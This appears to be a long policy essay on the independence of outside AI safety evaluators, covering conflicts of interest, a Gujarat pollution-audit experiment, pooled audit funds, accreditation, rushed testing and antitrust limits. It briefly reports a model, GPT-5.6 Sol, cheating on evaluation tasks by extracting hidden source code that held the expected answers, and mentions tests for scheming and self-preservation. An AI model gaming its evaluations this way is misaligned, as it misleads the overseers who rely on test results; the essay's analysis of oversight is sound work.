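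The choice of auditor can bias the result even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose three out of ten honest evaluators would accept a particular safety case. A developer that knows the field can pick one of the three, and the public then sees an approval that the other seven would have refused. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from choosing evaluators this way. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. Both have invited METR, a persistent critic, so they don't seem to be looking only for the mildest reviewer.

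### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The open letter that AI researchers signed in September 2026 set three minimum conditions for an independent evaluator. A leading AI company should not own or govern it, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture fails the second condition. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

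Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents Accenture's experience as an advantage, because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice. That is partly right, since a firm that relies on Claude for its own programmers and its clients has a reason to find out where Claude fails. But it has less reason to publish what it finds, because a damning report would hurt sales of its own Claude services. It could protect both businesses by telling Anthropic about the problem privately.

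The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, American law restricted the other services that an auditor can sell to a company it audits, but no such law covers AI evaluators.

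Faculty could reduce the potential conflict of interest if its evaluators had no share in Accenture's revenue from Claude and reported to managers who didn't sell it. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not acknowledge the conflict. Accenture's work for other developers may help somewhat. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic need not remain Accenture's only evaluation client. But if Accenture becomes the commercial partner of several developers, it will have the same conflict with each.

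Goodfire, whose work at OpenAI is mainly for the company's own researchers, might have had an even closer tie to it. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has far more at stake than a fee.

### Shares, jobs and friends

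Many people with the skills to evaluate AI used to work for AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out that they may still hold shares, which they often can't sell for some time. An evaluator with shares in Anthropic would lose money if a harsh report lowered the company's value, while one with shares in a rival would be tempted to be too harsh. Selling the shares would remove the conflict. Evaluators who can't sell yet should work on a different developer, ideally one that doesn't compete closely with the company whose shares they hold.

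Future jobs are harder to police because auditors can't disclose a job they only hope to get. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods. Someone leaving OpenAI would have to wait before auditing it, since they might otherwise review their own or their friends' decisions. Auditors of OpenAI would also have to wait before taking a job there, which would give them less reason to please the company in the hope of being hired.

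These waiting periods exclude people who know where to look. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, "and that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed". Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, probably knows the company's monitoring better than almost any outsider, but he is also in a public dispute with it, so readers might suspect him of bias. The best compromise is probably to let such people advise an audit team, with their history disclosed, and leave the verdict to somebody else.

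Social ties also matter in a field this small. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias". The Straits Times reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which doesn't address concerns about personal relationships.

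A developer should not be the judge of these conflicts. OpenAI can screen Transluce's team for conflicts of interest, but it has much less reason to object to someone who hopes to work for OpenAI than to someone who might pass its secrets to a rival. An evaluator should therefore publish its conflicts or report them to a third party, and AEF-1 covers this disclosure.

### The need for continued access

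An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to the industry still depends on the developer for future access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and "can almost dictate terms". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

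METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that working without a fee can do little to make an evaluator independent. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. In September, according to Tom's Guide, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. An evaluator with a large fee and a guaranteed right to publish might well have been freer than METR was in June.

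### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on whether such ties corrupt auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two years of work with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly emissions audit since 1996. The plants in the study chose and paid private auditors, who were supposed to take measurements in three seasons.

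The system worked badly despite sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

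The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within about ten days. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
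- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the real pollution in both groups.

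Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the backchecks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Among the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the backcheck readings. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, whereas these auditors seem to have written down numbers that would satisfy the client without attracting attention.

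Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant as complying with the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it had been assigned than at the plants that had hired it. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

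Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately. The regulator ordered closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

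The result for emissions is less secure than the one for honesty. It depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were real.

The experiment also tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers had not randomised the bonuses. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without backchecks would let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If auditors faced backchecks but were not randomly assigned, they would still have a reason to be lenient, because it would win them clients.

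### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest exists in AI, since developers choose their evaluators and control what the evaluators need to do their work. The finding about firms that worked under both systems is the most useful one for AI. It suggests that an auditor's good reputation isn't enough to settle doubts about an audit, because the same auditor may behave differently under different terms.

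Bias in AI evaluations is probably milder than it was among the Gujarati auditors, many of whom sold reports for less than the cost of the work. Nobody has shown an AI evaluator inventing results. The bias is more likely to be a gentler tone or a question left out, and METR has already admitted to some of this in its reports on developers.

The Gujarati engineers also had a clear measure: the limit for particulate matter was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer could repeat a reading using the same method. No instrument measures whether a developer's models pose a "low" risk of catastrophe, so nobody could pay an evaluator according to the accuracy of that verdict. A second evaluator could still repeat parts of the work, such as rerunning a test of hacking skill on the same checkpoint or grading a random sample of the same transcripts, and publish how often the two disagreed.

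Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, which made backchecks a strong deterrent. One audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that at least one of 15 is checked is 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96%. For an AI evaluator that finishes three audits a year, the chance would be only 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. Raising it to 90% would require backchecking about 54% of the evaluator's audits. That might mean only a handful of checks a year, because there are so few leading developers.

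An AI developer can also refuse an auditor it hasn't chosen, as long as access is voluntary. Plants in Gujarat could lose their water and electricity for failing to file an audit, yet roughly 30% filed none in a typical year of the experiment. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. More honest reports about AI developers may change little if nobody can act on them.

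### Are government evaluators more impartial?

A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers for money, so it avoids several of the ties described above. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and governments are weaker on political independence.

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation in September 2025 that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. DeepSeek had neither chosen nor paid CAISI, so by the usual tests CAISI was fully independent of DeepSeek. But the Commerce Department also exists to promote American industry, and its head, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

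The main criticism of CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is that an American department with a policy of beating Chinese competitors compared a Chinese company with its American rivals and judged it worse. CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements with American developers for early access to their models, but it needed nothing from DeepSeek, whose models are public.

None of this shows that the findings were wrong. Open models are often easier to misuse, and an evaluator with a motive can still be right. Outsiders with different interests can also check a government's verdict on an open model by repeating the tests, which would be much harder with an internal-only model. METR evaluated DeepSeek models in 2025, but it mainly measured how well they work on their own, so its results can't confirm CAISI's claims about security.

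Government evaluators may be more impartial than paid ones when they compare two domestic companies, but less impartial when they compare a domestic company with a foreign one. A government that has bought a developer's models, or boasted about them, may also go easier on that developer. Joint tests by several countries would help, particularly if the countries had different interests in the result.

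### Evaluators' own beliefs about AI risk

Sacks's criticism of METR concerns its ties. A separate worry is that evaluators' beliefs may bias them. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research all study how AI systems might escape human control, and many of their staff presumably chose the work because they think this could happen. Someone who expects a model to be dangerous may read an ambiguous transcript as evidence that it is.

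Their published findings provide some evidence against a strong bias of this kind, because they include statements that people determined to raise the alarm would have left out. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that there was "some pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue very long-term goals, and called it "really good news".

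Beliefs probably have more influence on which questions evaluators ask. Brundage and colleagues list four risks that audits should cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI's four pilots deal mainly with unintended behaviour. If every embedded evaluator worries most about loss of control, the public may learn a lot about deceptive models but very little about teenagers who can't stop talking to chatbots, even if each report is fair.

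Excluding people with strong views would be a mistake, because it would remove most of the people who have thought hard about the subject. Excluding only the pessimists would be one-sided, since a consultancy that installs AI in offices also has beliefs about AI, and its income depends on them. It is better for evaluators to write down, before seeing the evidence, what result would change their minds, and to include at least one person who expects the opposite answer. If the team still disagrees, it should publish the disagreement, as METR did when it reported that its main conclusion about Anthropic was not unanimous.

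### Pooled money and assigned auditors

No single remedy removes all these ties.

| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled fund that also picks the evaluator | Payment and choice by the developer | Dependence on access |
| Backchecks by a second evaluator | Bias in results that others can repeat | Judgement calls |
| Cooling-off periods | Past and future jobs | Friendships, and fewer experts to choose from |
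| Accreditation and oversight | Hidden conflicts and poor work | Payment by the developer |
| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | The new evaluator's wish to be chosen elsewhere |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators, so that no evaluator would have a commercial relationship with the company it assessed. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. By Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, $10 million would pay for 17 to 33 audits at the lowest assurance level. The cost would not be a serious obstacle, since Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution in that range.

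The difficult part is deciding who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, start the fund and contribute the first money, but that an independent nonprofit run it with advice from industry and civil society. If contributions are voluntary, though, developers could threaten to leave when they find the fund's evaluators too harsh. The evaluators could then end up lenient towards the whole industry instead of one company. A compulsory levy, with a board the developers can't appoint or dismiss, would avoid this, but it needs a law.

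Who chooses the evaluator matters at least as much as who pays, so the fund should not let a developer select from a list. It could draw at random from the qualified evaluators and let the developer object only for a stated reason, such as that the evaluator is currently working for a competitor. The field has only a few dozen organisations, and far fewer can study loss of control, so the draw would sometimes include only two or three candidates. Random assignment would work better for narrower tasks, such as rerunning a standard test.

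Legislators could also do this without a fund. From 2028, the Illinois law lets each developer choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. If the state assigned the auditors and collected their fees, it would remove two of the ties and leave the rest of the law unchanged.

### Accreditation, oversight and rotation

Accreditation means that a trusted body certifies evaluators as fit to do the work. Brundage and colleagues want a programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, so that a firm qualified to test biological risks would not automatically be qualified to audit security. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. That body decides who may do such audits, investigates auditors and can fine them.

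Gujarat's auditors were already certified, and the regulator could strike them off. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review, so a dishonest auditor had little to fear. An overseer of AI evaluators would need to see their unredacted working papers and repeat some of their tests. Certification alone might make things worse, because a weak audit would look official.

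An accrediting body could test candidates' competence by giving them a model with a deliberately hidden flaw. It could come close to measuring impartiality directly by giving two groups of evaluators the same invented safety case, labelled as OpenAI's for one group and as another developer's for the other. A consistent gap in their verdicts would show bias towards one of the companies. The sample would be small, and experienced evaluators might guess the purpose, but even a rough result would be better than relying on a signed declaration of independence.

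Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotation, which would require an evaluator to stop working with a company after a set period, as British rules do for listed companies. The evidence for rotation is weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest, since an auditor who lost one plant as a client could sell the same leniency to the next. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator testified for compulsory rotation, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt it.

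Rotation also has a drawback when a company is complicated, because each new evaluator has to learn it from scratch. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and now knows which questions the company answers poorly. Replacing METR with a newcomer would lose that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that longer assignments may suit auditors who need time to learn a client's books. For AI, it would be better to add a second evaluator for a year or two, with the same access as the first and no duty to agree with it. Anthropic already expects developers to work with several evaluators at once.

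## How competition between developers limits audits

Developers are wary of admitting an evaluator who also works with their competitors, because that person learns the secrets of each company. Competition also makes companies hurry to release models, which leaves little time for testing. A company that opens its records takes on a burden that its rivals avoid by keeping theirs closed.

### Less time before release

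In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said the work was less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

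The tests may also have become shallower. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests require custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, and the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, weaker models. Testers also worked on checkpoints that the company was still developing, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient.

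Both articles rely on the same Financial Times report, and many of its sources were anonymous. But METR publicly complained about the conditions under which it tested the same model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR said it had evaluated o3 in a "relatively short time" with only simple software for letting the model use tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. METR's published result therefore probably understated what o3 could do, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

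OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. This is consistent with METR's account. An early checkpoint helps evaluators set up their tests, but they still have to repeat the important ones on the model customers will get.

The hurry continued after 2025. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra. In its lawsuit, California blames the company's culture. The state's attorney general said it "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reported, but he still has to prove that in court.

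In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the longest software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

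METR did not blame a lack of time for this, but closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would take time, and an evaluator working to a developer's release date can't count on having it.

Delaying a release for an audit can cost a developer racing its competitors far more than the audit itself. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day. Holding it back for 20 business days (28 calendar days), the period AEF-1 often calls for, would cost $140 million. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit costs at most $600,000. The developer can avoid most of the delay by letting evaluators start earlier, but then they may test a version that changes before release.

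Evaluators also struggle when several developers release models at about the same time. METR published six reports on models from three developers between 31 January and 16 April 2025. One solution is to stop tying audits to releases. METR designed its spring 2026 pilot to examine whole companies and to be repeated periodically, regardless of launches. Such a review can take as long as it needs and can cover models used only inside the company. But it may come too late to stop a dangerous release, so it can't fully replace testing beforehand.

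### Secrets that travel with the auditor

An evaluator can help a developer's rival without copying any files. If they learn at one company that an expensive training method failed, they could save a rival months by advising against it, perhaps without remembering where they learned this.

The Reuters report in The Indian Express said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared leaks of this kind, but it gave no example of an evaluator causing one. The fear is still reasonable because both companies hope for very high valuations when they go public, and much of that value comes from methods their rivals don't have.

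In October the companies were considering having employees watch embedded teams at work. An observer would discourage staff from speaking freely and would learn what the evaluators were looking for and how, which could help the company prepare for the next audit. The companies were also considering barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

The effect of that ban depends on whether it covers whole organisations or only individuals. METR has six people at Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI too, so a ban covering whole organisations would make it give up one of them. A ban covering only individuals would be less restrictive, because METR could use separate teams. The big accounting firms audit competing companies this way, with duties of confidentiality.

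Even a ban that applied only to individuals would strain a small field, especially if it came with a waiting period. OpenAI lists cooling-off periods among the protocols for its pilots. If five developers each had a permanent team of six evaluators, 30 would always be at work. If each evaluator spent a year at one company and then waited six months before going to a rival, the field would need 45 people to fill those 30 positions, or 60 with a one-year wait. Evaluators could do public research while they waited, but somebody would have to pay them.

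The public would also lose auditors' ability to compare developers. METR looked at four rival developers in one month during its spring pilot, and an auditor who has seen how four companies monitor their AI agents can tell when a fifth does it badly.

Developers can protect confidential information with less drastic controls. Transluce's team will use devices and workspace that OpenAI provides, which makes it harder to take files away. METR thinks it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks.

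The AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, according to Bak-Coleman's critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). A developer that picks its own evaluators would presumably reject such a firm, so the gap would matter more if a fund or a regulator assigned them. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard's check on employment misses pending job offers. This second gap seems more urgent, because an evaluator about to join a rival is probably the person most likely to take secrets there.

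### Why a good company may stay silent

Some economists have argued that competition should make companies disclose information even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Three firms sell products worth 90, 60 and 30 to buyers. Buyers know these values but not which firm has which, so they value the product of any firm that stays silent at the average for the silent firms. If all three stay silent, each gets 60.

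Suppose disclosure is free and three firms are worth 90, 60 and 30. If none of them discloses, buyers value each at the average, 60. The firm worth 90 therefore discloses and gains 30. Buyers now know that the other two are worth 60 and 30, but not which is which, so they value each at 45. The firm worth 60 then discloses and gains 15. Buyers can infer that the remaining firm is worth 30, even if it stays silent.

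Now suppose disclosure costs 20. The 90 firm still discloses, because it ends up with 70 instead of 60. The 60 firm would gain only 15 before paying that cost, so it stays silent and gets 45. The 30 firm also gets 45, 15 more than it is worth, because buyers can't tell it from the 60 firm.

| | 90 firm | 60 firm | 30 firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody discloses | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Disclosure is free | 90 | 60 | 30 |
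| Disclosure costs 20 | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| The law makes all three disclose, at a cost of 20 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| The same law, if the cost falls to 8 | 82 | 52 | 22 |

For an AI developer, the cost of 20 would include staff time, delay and whatever rivals learn. Suppose 12 of the 20 is business lost to competitors that kept going while the honest firm stopped for its audit. A law that made all three firms stop would remove that loss and leave a cost of 8. Ignoring whatever the silent firms had gained from the delay, the 90 firm and the 60 firm would both do better under the law, and only the worst firm would do worse. This may be why a developer can sincerely ask for rules that it doesn't adopt on its own.

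The argument depends on three assumptions that fit AI badly. One is that firms can't lie. If the firm worth 30 could claim to be worth 90, disclosure would mean nothing, so an auditor has to check the claims. Another is that buyers notice which firms stay silent, but the companies in METR's spring pilot could drop out without the public knowing.

The weakest assumption is that buyers care enough about the difference. Many of the people an unsafe model could hurt are not its customers. Suppose buyers count only a third of the gap between the firms, and so value them at 70, 60 and 50. The best firm would gain only 10 by disclosing, so if disclosure cost 20, none of the three would disclose. Competition can therefore reward openness about speed or price and still do little to encourage openness about catastrophic risk.

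### Whether rivalry has made developers more open

Competition has sometimes helped audits. On 12 September 2026, Amodei offered to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic, and Altman matched the offer the same day. Sixty-five days later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. It probably would not have moved so fast if its main rival had said nothing.

But NPR reported that the pilots appeared much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Outsiders could compare the two pledges within hours, but comparing what evaluators could see took two months and a close reading of several contracts. If competition rewards only what outsiders can easily see, a company can match a rival's promise and then offer less access. Publishing the terms in a common format, as AEF-1 encourages, would make that harder.

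OpenAI and Anthropic also cooperated directly in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, they looked for problems such as flattering users, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests.

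Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but it saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at putting higher-priority instructions first and at recognising what they didn't know. The models did less well against jailbreaks, and their results on scheming were either very good or very bad, depending on the test.

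Anthropic's praise of OpenAI's o3 is the most persuasive result because Anthropic, as a competitor, had reason not to publish it. Testing a rival's models also brings in new ideas. Anthropic said that no single team could explore every useful way of testing a model, VentureBeat reported.

But the exercise had little effect on releases. The models were already on sale, and by the time the companies published their findings, both had released newer ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which they described as improved. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms, but promised to keep access open for safety tests. In the autumn of 2026, when the two companies agreed to much deeper checks, they chose outside groups to do them and gave each other no inside access.

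The disclosure example suggests why the mutual tests were possible. Each company gave away few secrets by letting a rival test its public models, and it got free expert criticism in return. Letting a competitor read training records would reveal far more.

### Common duties and joint standards

A legal duty to undergo audits is the most direct remedy because it places the same burden on all competitors at once. According to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

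The annual Illinois audit should spread the burden of opening records across developers, but it won't stop a developer from rushing a test before a release. A minimum testing period would, but it would also delay harmless updates unless the law exempted them, and an exemption would give developers a reason to call a major update a minor one. Companies outside the law's reach could still move faster, though a law in a large market like the EU would apply to any company that wanted to sell there.

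Developers could instead agree on shared standards, but competition law limits what they can agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint standard for testing models for deception would probably be fine, since courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. An agreement not to release new models before March looks much more like a conspiracy to restrict supply.

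Two developers that agreed to slow down because the race is unsafe could break US antitrust law, even if their intentions were good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, but the Court ruled that they couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

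Companies can also use standards against smaller rivals. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, paid for people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust laws could apply to such conduct. Large AI developers could likewise write an audit standard so expensive that only they could meet it.

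It would be safer for an outside body to write the standard and for each developer to decide separately whether to adopt it. AEF-1 already works roughly this way, because evaluators wrote it. An American law reduces the antitrust penalties for standards bodies that notify the government, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part in them. If developers want to agree on a testing period or a pause, they probably need a government to order it, or at least explicitly approve it.

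### Customers and insurers

Large customers could demand audits without waiting for a law. Visa and Mastercard require shops that accept their cards to meet a common security standard, and the biggest shops need a yearly assessment. A bank could similarly refuse to buy a model without an independent report that states how much time the evaluators had and what the developer withheld. In the disclosure example, this would widen the gap between what buyers pay a firm that discloses and what they pay one that doesn't.

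A bank would mostly ask about its own risks, such as leaks of its customers' data or bad advice from a chatbot. It has much less reason to pay for an audit of a model that the developer uses only internally. A government customer has more reason to, because an accident anywhere would harm its citizens. It could make audits a condition of its contracts if it was willing to do without the best model when a developer refused.

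Insurers have a more direct interest because they pay when something goes wrong. Suppose an insurer covers each developer for up to $1 billion of damage a year. A careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a loss that large, and a careless one has a 3% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each about $20 million a year, before its own costs. With a reliable audit, it could charge the careful one $10 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit good enough to catch negligence costs $1 million or more, so the careful developer would probably save money overall.

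The insurer could also exclude AI damage from its policies. If it does cover AI damage, the policy limit gives it less reason to try to prevent the worst accidents. With a $1 billion limit, it would pay only $1 billion for an accident that caused $50 billion of damage, so it would have no financial reason to care whether an audit could prevent the other $49 billion.
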